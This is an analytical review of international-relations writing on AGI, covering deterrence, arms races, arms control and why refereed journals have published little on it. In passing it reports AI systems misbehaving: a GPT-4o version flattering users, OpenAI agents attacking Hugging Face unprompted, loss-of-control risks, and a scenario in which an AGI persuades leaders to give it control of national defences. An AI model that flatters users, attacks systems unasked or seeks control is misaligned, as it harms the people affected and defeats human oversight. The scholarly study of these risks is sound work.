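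But a defender can't test its deterrent against an unknown AGI either, and may respond in dangerous ways. Fearon mentions missiles programmed before launch so that nobody could interfere with them afterwards, which would also stop their owner from calling them off. He accepts that restoring deterrence could bring arms races and new risks. His paper is therefore a better argument against attacking or racing than for expecting a calm transition.

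Fearon is most worried about small groups. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. States have reasons to hold back, including retaliation and the danger to their own populations, but a terrorist may not. He also expects AGI to help many actors spread propaganda, leaving people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, though he doubts that it could win over huge majorities to a single view.

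Fearon offers this part of the paper as a guess, and some of his own reasoning counts against it. A terrorist with a recipe still has to make and deliver the agent, just as a weapon design needs factories. Fearon acknowledges this in a footnote and says the worst case would be an easily designed pathogen that spread by itself. He also quotes a review that found experts divided on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen.

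### Kreps and Brundage: slow and unclear, or fast and careless

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself can make others feel less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem gets worse when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Kreps argues that AI is especially hard to assess because progress is hidden in data, code and private computers, not in missiles that a satellite can count. She therefore thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments expect a transformative system but don't know how close their rivals are, and that faster and more open development would shorten it.

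She also expects AGI to help prevent wars once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade and to work out how an opponent would interpret them. Rival states would keep their own systems but could agree on common methods for testing them, to make their forecasts more similar.

Her historical example doesn't fit the claim well. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Those crises came after the atomic bomb, and the most dangerous, over Cuba, came 17 years after it. Her reasons for finding AI hard to assess would also still hold after the first AGI, since each side would be wondering about the other's next model.

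Kreps's argument also depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. With that much information, a slow race might be as stable as a fast one, and governments would have longer to prepare. She admits that a state that opens up could lose out to one that stays secret.

The proposed simulations conflict with Fearon's paper in the same volume. Fearon argues that there is no real data for testing forecasts of a war between nuclear powers, so it would be hard to tell whether AGI had improved them or made them more misleading. If two governments shared a wrong forecast, both might become more confident. Kreps recognizes that shared systems could compound flawed assumptions, but she doesn't explain how leaders would notice.

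Brundage thinks speed is the danger because companies competing to be first will cut corners on safety, and governments will do the same as they bring AI into their armed forces. By 2025 outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks with a finished model, whereas two years earlier some companies had held finished models back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. In their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they might relax their safeguards if others did.

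Brundage describes four kinds of crisis that this could cause. In a "flash war", automated systems on both sides would escalate before people could step in, much as trading programs caused a sudden stock-market crash in 2010. A state might attack to stop a rival's AI project. Terrorists might use AI to build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack. People might also lose control of an advanced system. To reduce these risks, he wants common safety and security standards, inspections to check that countries and companies follow them, and penalties such as losing access to chips.

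His evidence is strongest on the companies. His inference from careless product launches to careless armies is less certain, since he concedes that procurement rules and a preference for human control may slow military use. His dates also look early. He predicted that AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, and would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The *AI 2027* team had a similar timetable and later judged its own forecasts for 2025 too fast. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone asking them to, which supports his concern about loss of control, although the attack alone doesn't show that competition was the cause.

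Much of the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage, whom the editors present as opposites, comes from how long they expect the period of uncertainty to last. Kreps worries that it could last for decades, while Brundage expects it to be nearly over within about two years. Both want governments to know more about each other's systems. Kreps would have much less reason to hurry if inspections could provide that knowledge without a race, and Brundage would have less reason to object to speed if inspections were already working.

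A referee would probably also have questioned Brundage's use of "preemptive war" for an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. In Mueller's chapter, that is a preventive attack, while a pre-emptive attack is one a state launches because it expects the enemy to strike first. Mueller notes that the law may permit only pre-emptive attacks.

### Vaynman and Volpe: the dead zone and the cartel

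Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspectors would need deep access to tell whether a state was cheating. It is also built into so many parts of the economy and the armed forces that deep access would expose secrets unrelated to any agreement. Nuclear energy, by contrast, mostly stays in its own facilities, so an inspector at a power plant learns little about the host's tanks or factories.

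They conclude that an international inspection agency for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, would fail, and that states should try to keep AI-equipped weapons distinguishable from civilian products instead of limiting AI itself. They point out that governments have done this before, without intending to. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s both countries had put the missiles in remote underground silos to survive an attack and kept the space rockets above ground to carry heavier loads, so an observer could tell the two apart.

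Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies for military AI, modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and kept sensitive technology from India until 2008. Members of the AI cartel might put verifiable digital marks in military systems, run those systems on separate hardware or require them to show how they reach decisions. They would sell advanced military AI only to buyers that comply.

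They argue that companies would join out of self-interest, as companies have joined other schemes. Timber companies get higher prices for wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. These cases show why a company might accept rules, but inspectors can trace or sample timber and chemicals more easily than software.

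The marks would identify the systems of states that follow the rules, but a cheating state could leave the mark off a military system and call it civilian. To catch it, inspectors would have to examine unmarked systems, which brings back the access problem that put AI in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe propose regular audits and monitoring of the places where members develop military AI, but they don't explain why states that reject intrusive inspections would accept these.

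They state the conditions under which the cartel could work. Any secret advantage would have to be short-lived, the gains from cheating would have to be limited, and the rules couldn't reveal damaging private information. The first country to reach AGI would also have to be unable to gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its adversaries. These conditions appear in a footnote, though they exclude the case that alarms Aschenbrenner and Brundage. Readers who share Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence will find them easier to accept.

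Brundage also disagrees with Vaynman and Volpe about whether anyone can control AI through its hardware. The two write that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or special factories, and they cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American export controls. Brundage sees the small number of advanced chipmakers as the basis for inspections modelled on those of the nuclear and chemical agencies. Yet according to the volume's opening pages, the authors "collectively argue that traditional arms control is ill-suited for AGI". Referees or a common workshop might have made the two sides answer each other. Governments need that answer to decide whether to spend their effort on tracking chips or on labelling weapons.

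### Three essays from November 2025

Perry World House (2025) devoted its annual security conference on 6 and 7 October to AI. Henry and Shattuck (2025) summarized the discussion in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*. Participants complained about vague definitions of AGI and called the "AGI race" ill-defined, with no clear measure of victory. They generally thought attacks on data centres developing AGI were unlikely. Experts on the AGI panel recommended fitting AGI into existing strategic frameworks instead of inventing new theories.

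That advice may be sound, but it also benefits people whose careers rest on the existing frameworks, just as forecasts of imminent AGI benefit people who sell AI. The report and the September volume are also not independent confirmations, because Natalia Henry had co-edited the volume and the report cites Fearon's paper for its claim that AI won't remove a rival's ability to retaliate. The report's first 16 footnotes cite at least nine *Foreign Affairs* essays and two articles from refereed journals.

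Perry World House published essays alongside the report on 24 November. In one of them, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Alex Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, began by saying he was "not equipped to speak with confidence" about how likely AGI was in the near future. He asked only how AGI would affect war if it came.

Weisiger expects AGI to make better and faster decisions than people. He argues that better decisions would help less than one might think because enemies learn to be unpredictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come, and if the Allies had understood sooner, they could have cut off the German army. Even if an AGI found the best available plan, the plan could still fail. Faster decisions would help on the battlefield, but opponents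 adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by countering new drones with jamming and nets. An army using AGI would also keep losing equipment and could fight only as fast as factories replaced it.

The example from Ukraine shows two sides adapting at roughly the same speed. Someone who expects AGI to speed up research and automate factories would say it would upset that balance. Weisiger also predicts that a military AGI would have blind spots because today's AI makes basic mistakes. He may be right, but he had set out to avoid forecasting the technology.

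Weisiger has a stronger answer to the most extreme case, in which a country with AGI could disable other countries' nuclear arsenals. An article on the website Lawfare considers this scenario, in which the country would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute from everyone else. Weisiger thinks this highly unlikely, and he adds that nuclear powers have often struggled in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Even a sole nuclear power might not get its way in ordinary disputes, let alone rule the world.

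In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Erin Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, classifies AGI as "non-kinetic", meaning that it works through information and has a military effect only when people connect it to equipment such as a pipeline or a fighter jet. It could do other harm without such equipment, for example through deepfakes that leave leaders and citizens unsure what is true. She draws on the history of arms control to compare how governments have regulated older kinetic and non-kinetic technologies.

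She finds binding treaties mostly for the kinetic cases of aviation, chemical and biological weapons, spaceflight and nuclear weapons. In the three non-kinetic cases, UN expert groups have produced only voluntary guidance on the internet, the International Telecommunication Union has coordinated the radio spectrum, and no agreement restricts automation. She concludes that states are more likely to govern AGI through norms than through arms-control treaties.

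She classifies chemical and biological weapons as kinetic, but they poison and infect people, and military writers wouldn't normally call them kinetic. Autonomous weapons are also on her kinetic list but have only a non-binding political declaration. She describes the arrangements for non-kinetic technologies as informal at best, although the international radio regulations are a binding treaty. Governments may respond mainly to harm that they can see and count, in which case a disaster caused by AGI could produce a treaty faster than her comparison suggests. She compares only nine technologies and doesn't explain why she chose them, so her evidence can't settle the matter.

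Jon Lindsay of the Georgia Institute of Technology doesn't assume that AGI is coming, even for the sake of argument. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He compares predictions of AGI to religious prophecy and calls much of the talk about it bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech meant to persuade without concern for the truth.

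Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and argues that AI companies and defence contractors both gain from fear of a Chinese victory. He worries more about a financial crash after disappointment with AI, and about officers and officials losing the habit of thinking for themselves. His own argument against AGI is that computers don't care about anything. They can predict, he writes, but people still have to supply the values and judgement that decide what a war is for.

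His case against AGI is weaker than his case against the hype. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, the most demanding definition in either collection. A system that outperformed people at most paid work would not meet this definition but could still transform an economy or an army. A machine can also do great damage without caring about anything. Money gives some people a reason to exaggerate, but that doesn't prove their forecasts wrong.

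Lindsay also accuses Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of contradicting themselves in a book on AI, because they write that AI will be a key determinant of world order and that it is a destabilizing force. Both could be true, since the second statement refers to what happens if the emergence of AI is "unmanaged". He then invokes the "principle of explosion", the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, and calls it a fallacy, though it is valid in classical logic. Outside reviewers often catch small slips like these.

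### The same authors in refereed journals

Vaynman and Volpe's chapter depends on peer-reviewed work. They developed the idea of the dead zone in a 2023 article in *International Organization*, a leading IR journal, for which they rated how easily observers could tell military from civilian uses of all major weapon technologies of the past 150 years. The chapter applies the idea to AI by reasoning and analogy, without new measurements, and they leave the cartel's detailed rules to a later study. Even so, they confidently write that efforts to control AI itself are "doomed to fail" and that the barriers are "insurmountable" whatever the political conditions. They cite eleven journal articles, including three that one or both of them wrote. Brundage cites two journal articles and relies mostly on arXiv papers, company documents and think-tank reports.

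Fearon's best-known refereed article, "Rationalist Explanations for War" (*International Organization*, 1995), is 36 pages long and uses a mathematical model of two states bargaining. In the model, a declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The theory fits an AGI race closely, but Fearon doesn't cite the article or use a model in the 2025 paper. He could have used the theory to show how much a rival's power would have to grow before an attack made sense, and how far nuclear weapons limit what a stronger rival could demand.

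He relies on thought experiments and writes informally, using phrases such as "my guess would be" and admitting several times that he doesn't know something. Near the start he writes that AGI is not likely to undo the core effects of the nuclear revolution, but in the conclusion he writes more confidently that it "will not". A journal editor would probably have asked him to make these claims consistent.

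Lindsay's essay differs most in tone from its author's academic work, though not in substance. He and the economist Avi Goldfarb had argued in *International Security* that AI makes human judgement more important in war because it makes prediction easier. The essay covers that argument in a few sentences and gives far more space to the people who promote AGI.

An invitation removed the risk that keeps many scholars from writing about AGI. Invited scholars knew that an editor wanted the paper, so they didn't have to persuade referees that the subject was respectable or show how a short argument advanced a scholarly debate. Most already had secure reputations, so an informal paper would do them little harm. But a doctoral student with a better argument had no obvious way to get invited.

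Because their premise was conditional, Fearon and Weisiger didn't have to forecast AGI and could concentrate on deterrence and war, where they had more to offer than most AI researchers. Their claims are also easier to check than a forecast, since a critic can ask how an attacker would locate hidden warheads or how quickly an army could replace its drones. But a government can't use a conditional argument to judge how likely the danger is, and each author still has to make assumptions about what AGI can do.

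A web search for the title of Fearon's paper found no journal version. This is weak evidence that he did not pursue journal publication, since he may have revised the paper under another title or it may still be with referees. Mueller's next paper on the subject, written with David Frelinger, was published by RAND in 2026. Vaynman and Volpe published their theory in a journal first and applied it to AGI two years later, in a volume that printed their text almost as they had submitted it.

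## How refereed journals review a manuscript, and what that means for writing on AGI

If Vaynman and Volpe had sent their chapter on AGI to a refereed journal, it would have gone through several stages of review, and editors reject most manuscripts at one of them.

### From submission to print

Authors submit manuscripts to *International Security* without their names on them, and at least one editor reads each one. The editors send suitable manuscripts to two or three outside referees. According to the Belfer Center guidelines, the most common reason for rejection at any journal is that the manuscript doesn't suit it.

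Good referee reports don't guarantee publication. All the journal's editors (the guidelines list five) read the manuscripts that referees liked and choose among them for each quarterly issue, holding few over for later. An article on AGI therefore competes with the other manuscripts that referees liked that quarter. The editors may invite the author to revise and resubmit without promising publication, and they reject several revised manuscripts each year.

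After acceptance, an in-house manuscript editor works with the author on clarity and organization. Like *Foreign Affairs*, the journal lacks the staff to verify all quotations, numbers and citations, and it holds the author responsible for their accuracy. Refereeing adds criticism of the argument by specialists, who may not notice a wrong figure.

*International Security* received 280 article manuscripts between April 2022 and March 2023, according to a notice copied by the research index X-MOL. An older profile, the Belfer Center's *International Security*, says the journal publishes about 20 articles a year. That still looks right, since the Winter 2026 issue has five articles, two of them about AI, according to the contents list in *International Security* (2026) from IDFR, a Malaysian diplomatic institute. Publishing 20 of 280 manuscripts would be an acceptance rate of about 7 per cent.

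The *American Political Science Review*, which covers the whole discipline, accepted 7.9 per cent of manuscripts in 2023. Its editors desk-rejected 45.7 per cent and turned down another 43.1 per cent after review (American Political Science Review, 2024). About 15 per cent of the manuscripts that reached referees and got a final answer were accepted. The editors who took over in June 2024 wrote in their first report that they would send out only the most promising manuscripts, to spare reviewers.

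Average decision times can mislead because they include quick desk rejections. The *American Journal of Political Science* took a mean of 29 days to reach a first decision, including desk rejections, which took four days (AJPS 2025). *Security Studies* took an average of nine days to reach a first decision in 2024, but 75 days if the manuscript went to referees. Its acceptance rate was 11 per cent, according to the publisher's page *About this journal*, which also gives these decision times.

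### A manuscript begun in January 2025

Suppose a scholar started an article on AGI and deterrence in January 2025, spent six months writing it and submitted it on 1 July. *International Security* says that decisions ordinarily take no more than three to four months, and that editing and publication take five to six months. *Security Studies* reported an average of 98 days from acceptance to online publication. The journal *International Relations* averaged 360 days from submission to publication for the 24 articles it published in 2025, according to its *Activity Report*. The table allows three months for any revision the editors request and assumes that a second decision takes as long as the first.

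| What happens to the manuscript | When it appears |
|---|---|
| *International Security* accepts it without asking for a new version | March to May 2026 |
| *International Relations* publishes it at its average speed | Late June 2026 |
| *International Security* asks for a revision, then accepts it | September to December 2026 |
| *International Security* rejects it after four months; the author reworks it for a month, and *Security Studies* accepts it after one revision | Early November 2026 |

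The article would therefore appear between 14 and 23 months after the author began it. Most manuscripts would do worse, since the table includes only those that some journal eventually accepts. Articles on other subjects and in other journals are slow to appear too. All 24 articles that *International Relations* published in 2025 had been submitted in earlier years, 22 in 2024 and two in 2023.

Much happened while this imaginary article was in the queue. In January 2025 *AI 2027* had not yet come out. By February 2026 its authors had graded their first year of predictions, and by that autumn OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. An author whose article was already in editing could have added a paragraph about the attack, but the referees would have judged the manuscript without it.

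Slow review matters more for some claims than for others. A manuscript that relied on the size of the American lead over China, which some estimates put at only a few months, could be out of date before the first referee report arrived. The delay would not have affected Fearon's argument that nobody can rehearse a disarming first strike. Review times therefore push authors towards claims that don't depend on the current state of the technology. This may improve the claims, but it leaves officials without help on questions they have to answer this year.

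### Where a manuscript on AGI runs into trouble

*International Security* has a category for technology in its guidelines and welcomes articles that challenge received opinion, but the guidelines don't mention AGI. Editors' published rules explain some of the difficulties an AGI manuscript would face, and others can only be inferred from how refereeing works.

Format is the best-documented obstacle. Each year the editors turn away many short, undocumented papers made up mainly of opinion and advocacy. They prefer articles that people will still read with interest in perhaps a decade. They also ask authors to define key terms precisely at the start, so some of the writers who move between human-level AI and superintelligence would have had to choose one. The short papers in the RAND and Perry World House volume would all have needed expanding.

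According to the guidelines, a manuscript's chances will also probably fall if it has already appeared elsewhere or soon will, though the editors decide case by case. Scholars who published an argument about AGI in a magazine or a think-tank volume because the subject was urgent may have made it harder to publish the full version in a journal. They can at least submit to *International Security* and other journals at once if they tell its editors, who say they allow this because they take months to decide.

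Journals differ in how much theory they demand. *International Organization* wants articles that propose generalizable theories, improve social scientific knowledge or offer new empirical insights. *International Relations* rejects opinion pieces and papers without a theoretical framework. *International Security* is more flexible. Its executive editor, Jacqueline Hazelton, wrote in *A Message from the Executive Editor of International Security* (Duck of Minerva, 2022) that a manuscript could make a theoretical, historical, empirical or policy contribution, and that no article had to do everything.

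When editors want theory, an author writing on AGI may face one of two objections. If AGI is one more technology that makes some states stronger, existing theories of shifting power already cover it, and a referee can ask what is new. If AGI would overturn those theories, the referee will want evidence, and there is none yet. This is an inference, but it would help explain why Vaynman and Volpe built their theory on existing weapons before turning to AGI.

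Referees also can't check the premise, since no specialist can establish whether AGI will arrive by 2030. A referee who doubts that it will may see no reason to read a long article about its consequences. Conditional arguments like Fearon's and Weisiger's only partly avoid this problem, because most of the dispute is over whether a condition such as "if AGI could find every submarine" could be met, and a sceptical referee may reply that anything follows from a strong enough assumption. Editors haven't published figures on how often this leads to rejection, so its importance is a guess.

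Choosing referees is also difficult. Suppose an author claims that governments could verify a limit on AI training by tracking chips, and that this would make a treaty stable. A computer scientist can judge the first claim and a security scholar the second, but both may approve their own half without anyone checking whether the kind of tracking that is feasible is good enough for the treaty. The journal's preference for articles that non-specialists can follow makes this worse, because the author has to cut technical evidence that the computer scientist would want to see, or simplify it, though an online appendix can hold some of it. The problem is manageable, since editors of several journals will have met it with articles on missile defence or cyberattacks, but those subjects have specialists who know both sides. AGI strategy had few of them in 2025, and many worked for AI companies or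 the think tanks that had already published on it.

Journal editors evidently accept predictions derived from a known theory, though scholars often suspect that journals prefer past cases and distrust forecasts. The journals' preference for work with a long shelf life gives that suspicion some support. But as the Soviet Union weakened and then broke up, *International Security* published several influential articles that used theory to predict what would follow. In one of them, "Back to the Future" (1990), John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would become more violent. Forecasts that extrapolate computing power are not based on a theory of this kind.

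Editors' statements about AI in submissions mostly concern text that AI helped to write. *International Security* follows its publisher, MIT Press, which refuses to list an AI tool as an author and requires writers to disclose any text, images or data that such tools produced. *Foreign Affairs* is stricter and bans AI-written text outright. The editors of *International Relations* complain of irresponsible use of generative AI in the manuscripts they receive. If such tools make it easy to produce passable manuscripts, editors will have to reject more of them quickly, which could hurt papers on unusual subjects. The *American Journal of Political Science* reports that international relations manuscripts rose from 13 to 18 per cent of its submissions in the year to October 2025, but there is no evidence that AI was the reason.

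### Faster formats

Posting accepted articles online before they have a place in a printed issue, as *Security Studies* does, is the simplest way to save time. It doesn't shorten refereeing, which takes longer than production for any manuscript that needs revising.

Editors can also commission work. In the 1980s *International Security* printed "Policy Focus" sections, which were sets of short commissioned articles on one topic. The editors later dropped them because they took space from full-length refereed articles and looked too much like what other periodicals published. A similar section on AGI would have resembled the RAND and Perry World House volume, and could have come out nearly as fast.

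Special issues do something similar at greater length. *New Issue* (2025), a notice dated 11 December, lists the contents of an *International Organization* special issue on the future of world order, with an introduction by its editors. One article, by Stacie Goddard and Abraham Newman, deals with the Trump administration. Trump's second term was then less than 11 months old, so if the article concerns events of that term, its authors, referees and editors worked much faster than usual. Editors can evidently work faster when they have decided in advance that a subject matters, but nobody has made that decision for an anonymous manuscript on AGI.

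Forums, in which several scholars briefly answer the same question, suit a subject on which there is no settled evidence. Letters are shorter. *International Security* accepts letters of up to 1,000 words about articles it has published, tries to print them within a year, and lets the author reply in the same issue. A reader who thought a published article had ignored AGI could say so in a letter, if the editors chose to print it.

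*Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, publishes long articles with references, some much like those in *International Security*, but it has never used peer review. Footnotes in an AGI article there therefore don't mean that anonymous referees have examined it.

### The case for the filter, and the case against

In *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, Sean Lynn-Jones defends publishing policy research in a refereed journal. He worked on the editorial team of *International Security* from 1987 until he retired in 2018, and for most of that time he read and evaluated every manuscript. He concedes that no single article in the journal had an immediate and profound effect on policy. But he argues that future officials read these articles as students and carry the ideas into government, and that a series of articles can gradually make an unfamiliar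 policy respectable. He thinks articles are especially useful when they criticize a bad idea that powerful institutions have an interest in preserving.

That last point applies well to AGI, since many of the loudest forecasts come from companies that sell AI. Lynn-Jones also doubts that publishing quickly brings as much influence as people suppose. When Kennan's *Foreign Affairs* essay, the usual example of an article that changed history, came out in July 1947, American policy already reflected many of its ideas. Kennan was an official and had made much of the same case in a telegram to the State Department in February 1946.

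Refereeing also gives little-known writers a way to publish, an advantage the commissioned volumes lacked. In its first five years, *International Security* mostly published short essays by current or aspiring policymakers, often with little or no documentation, and looked a good deal like *Foreign Affairs*. As its editors sought out refereed research in the 1980s, it became an outlet for younger scholars. A doctoral student whom nobody would invite to write about AGI can still submit an anonymous manuscript, and the referees won't know that the author has no government experience.

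Slow influence is a weaker defence of refereeing if AGI is close. Students who absorb an idea in 2026 will reach senior posts in the 2040s, too late if anything like Aschenbrenner's dates turn out to be right. If AGI is decades away or never comes, the delay does little harm, and careful early work would be worth more than many hurried essays. Whether refereeing is worth the delay therefore depends partly on forecasts of whether and when AGI will arrive, which referees can't check.

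As he prepared to become lead editor of *International Studies Quarterly*, Daniel Nexon wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that he was rather critical of peer review and of how little international relations scholars study it. Defenders say that referees improve articles and stop bad ones, and critics say that they block unfamiliar ideas, but a field that hardly studies its own reviewing has little evidence for either claim.

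Michael Desch argues more broadly in *Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019) that as social scientists came to value technique and the standards of their own discipline, they had less to offer people who make decisions about war. Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt complained in 2013 that scholars were testing narrow hypotheses and neglecting theory, which officials need to diagnose a problem. This criticism applies especially to AGI, because nobody can run a statistical test on a technology that doesn't exist, and scholars who prize such tests would leave the subject to other writers.

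Lynn-Jones himself gives an example that supports the critics. Relatively few international relations scholars in the 1950s assessed the domino theory, the belief that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, or asked how much Southeast Asia mattered as the United States became more involved in Vietnam. He suggests that professional incentives, including funding, may have steered them away from relevant and controversial questions. Slow reviewing can't have been the main cause, because scholars had more than a decade to write. If the same incentives are at work now, quicker decisions and online publication would help scholars who have already written about AGI but would do little to persuade others to start.

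## What refereed journals have published on AGI since 2023

A search of nine leading journals from January 2023 to November 2026 found no article mainly about AGI or superintelligence. It found three in other outlets, the earliest from the summer of 2025, and only one of those outlets is known to use referees. International relations scholars have had only four years since ChatGPT's release to examine AGI.

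The nine journals have published little about the claim that AI will soon match or surpass people and give the first state to have it a lasting advantage. Several did publish articles on autonomous weapons or an AI arms race years before ChatGPT, and *International Security* printed two articles on AI in its Winter 2025/26 issue.

### How far the search reached

Five of the nine journals deal mainly with war and strategy: *International Security*, *Security Studies*, the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, *Texas National Security Review* and *Survival*. The other four, *International Organization*, *International Studies Quarterly*, *International Affairs* and *Review of International Studies*, cover international relations as a whole. *Survival* doesn't use peer review, but security scholars write for it and cite it alongside the others.

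The search used lists of contents where it could find them, and keyword searches for AGI. It covered some journals much better than others.

| Journal | What the search covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| *International Security* | Titles in seven issues, Winter 2024/25 to Summer 2026; no list for Fall 2026 | Two articles on AI, none on AGI |
| *International Organization* | Titles in five issues, early 2023 to early 2024 | No title that names AI |
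| *Security Studies* | Keywords only | Nothing on AGI |
| *International Studies Quarterly* | Keywords only | Nothing on AGI |
| *Journal of Strategic Studies* | Keywords only | Nothing on AGI |
| *Texas National Security Review* | One keyword search; titles in the Summer 2026 issue | Nothing on AGI, no title that names AI |
| *International Affairs* | No list of contents and no search result | Unknown |
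| *Review of International Studies* | One keyword search | Nothing on AGI; one 2024 article on AI and moral agency |
| *Survival* | One keyword search; titles in two issues and part of a third, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nothing on AGI; three articles and a review essay on AI |

The evidence is best for *International Security*, with seven issues containing 34 articles, not counting letters and editors' notes. The only two articles with titles about AI are in the Winter 2025/26 issue, and the Summer 2025, Fall 2025, Spring 2026 and Summer 2026 issues have none. The summer 2026 issue of *Texas National Security Review*, titled *New Challenges, Shifting Perspectives*, has articles on nuclear psychology, space diplomacy and undersea cables.

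The searches could easily have missed an article in the journals that were checked only by keyword. There is no evidence either way for *International Affairs*. Anyone who wants a firmer answer could check digests such as *Zeitschrifteninhalte 4.23*, in which HSFK, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, reprints the contents of many journals, including *Security Studies* and *Review of International Studies*.

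Searching by keyword also misses articles that use another term for AGI in the title, such as "strong AI" or "transformative AI". More importantly, it misses articles that address a question on which an AGI argument depends without mentioning AI at all. "Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'", in *International Security*'s Summer 2026 issue, is about new technology, the vulnerability of submarines and the future of mutual assured destruction. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AI depends heavily on whether submarines can stay hidden. An official who wants to know whether AGI could end deterrence may learn more from the article on submarines than from several with AGI in the title.

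*International Organization* published two similar articles in 2023. One is the article on dual-use technology from which Vaynman and Volpe took their "dead zone". The other, "Hacking Nuclear Stability", uses wargames to study how uncertainty about technology affects escalation. The journals have therefore published more on the questions behind the AGI debate than a count of titles suggests, but readers have to make the connection themselves.

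### What IR scholars had written about AI by 2024

The literature on AI in general is larger and older than the literature on AGI. Ingvild Bode reviewed it in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, which *The RUSI Journal* published in 2024 and which was later translated into Arabic. She asked whether scholars were explaining AI with existing concepts from international relations or needed new ones.

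She found that international relations journals had been publishing on AI since years before ChatGPT, which was earlier than she had expected. The early articles were almost all about war, especially autonomous weapons, and the subject widened as armed forces began to use AI to sort data and advise commanders. The works she cites include articles on AI and strategy in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* from 2016, on autonomous weapons in *Survival* from 2017 and on the AI arms race in *Texas National Security Review* from 2021.

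Bode sorts the research into four established themes and three emerging ones, none of which is AGI. The established themes are the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. The emerging themes are rethinking what technology is, moving beyond the idea of an arms race, and studying which actors, such as companies, take part in governing AI.

Work on the balance of power comes closest. Many scholars in this area reason that if AI strengthens a state's armed forces and economy, the leader in AI will gain influence, so rivals are almost bound to compete over it. Bode compares this to Jervis's security dilemma. A more sceptical group, mostly scholars of military innovation, replies that AI is less revolutionary than it looks. Bode cites a 2022 *International Security* article that argued drones had not transformed air warfare.

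Both sides can make their arguments with concepts the field already had. Bode finds that strategic studies mostly adds AI to existing theories and sees no pressing need for new ones. The field tends to treat technology either as a neutral tool or as a force that develops by its own logic, to which states can only adapt. Aschenbrenner's essay takes the second view to an extreme, since he thinks a government AGI project is coming whatever anyone prefers. Scholars who reject that view could criticize him on the same grounds, but in 2024 they were still directing that criticism at the idea of an AI arms race.

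Bode was still consulting sources in mid-June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, so her review does not cover what IR scholars wrote afterwards. It does show that 19 months after ChatGPT's release, a specialist who had read widely on AI saw no body of IR work on AGI that deserved its own heading.

Bode also observes that scholars like to propose new concepts, partly because academic publishing rewards it. That should have drawn them to AGI, and if journals rewarded only novelty, someone would probably have written a theory of it by 2024. Other pressures must have discouraged them, and a plausible one is the difficulty of satisfying a referee about a technology that doesn't exist.

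### Three articles about AGI itself

The earliest article the search found is *Thinking about Strategy in an Artificial Superintelligence Arms Race*, by Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, and Craig Wiener (2025). It appeared in the Summer 2025 issue of *Defense & Strategic Studies Online*, which was then in its first volume. The search did not establish whether the journal uses outside referees. Ford also offered the article as a free download from his own website in September, so readers could find it much as they found Aschenbrenner's essay.

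Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025, is the earliest article on AGI as such that the search found in a journal known to be refereed. Its full title calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Mueller (not Karl Mueller of RAND) works at the Georgia Institute of Technology, as does Lindsay, another sceptic.

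Mueller's title makes two independent claims, that AGI is an illusion and that it distracts governments. An illusion could do little harm to policy if officials who talk about AGI still pass sensible laws on privacy or cyber security, and AGI could be possible and still distract governments from current problems. Critics of AGI often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for both. Showing that AGI distracts governments requires evidence about what legislators and regulators neglected because of it, which a public policy scholar is well placed to collect, while showing that it is an illusion requires an argument about what machines can do.

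Criticism of an idea that powerful companies promote is the kind of work Lynn-Jones thought refereed journals did especially well. But sceptical articles also face an easier review than those that assume AGI will come, because a referee who doubts the technology has no reason to object to a sceptical premise.

Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, takes the opposite position. He expects AGI within a decade and thinks it will be the most powerful weapon people ever make. Ben Zweibelson works at US Space Command, but a disclaimer states that the views are his own. Marine Corps University Press published the article on 12 February 2026 in its online series *Expeditions with MCUP*. The search did not establish whether outside referees read it.

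Zweibelson opens with a story in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, China follows in 2027 by stealing and copying the technology, and the American government seizes the companies. By 2030 AGI has produced almost a century of scientific progress and a defence that makes incoming missiles useless. The American system then persuades American leaders to give it control of all the country's defences. Within 12 hours the Chinese system decides that this is a threat and responds. Neither system is allowed to harm people, so they destroy each other's technology, and humanity falls back to seventeenth-century conditions.

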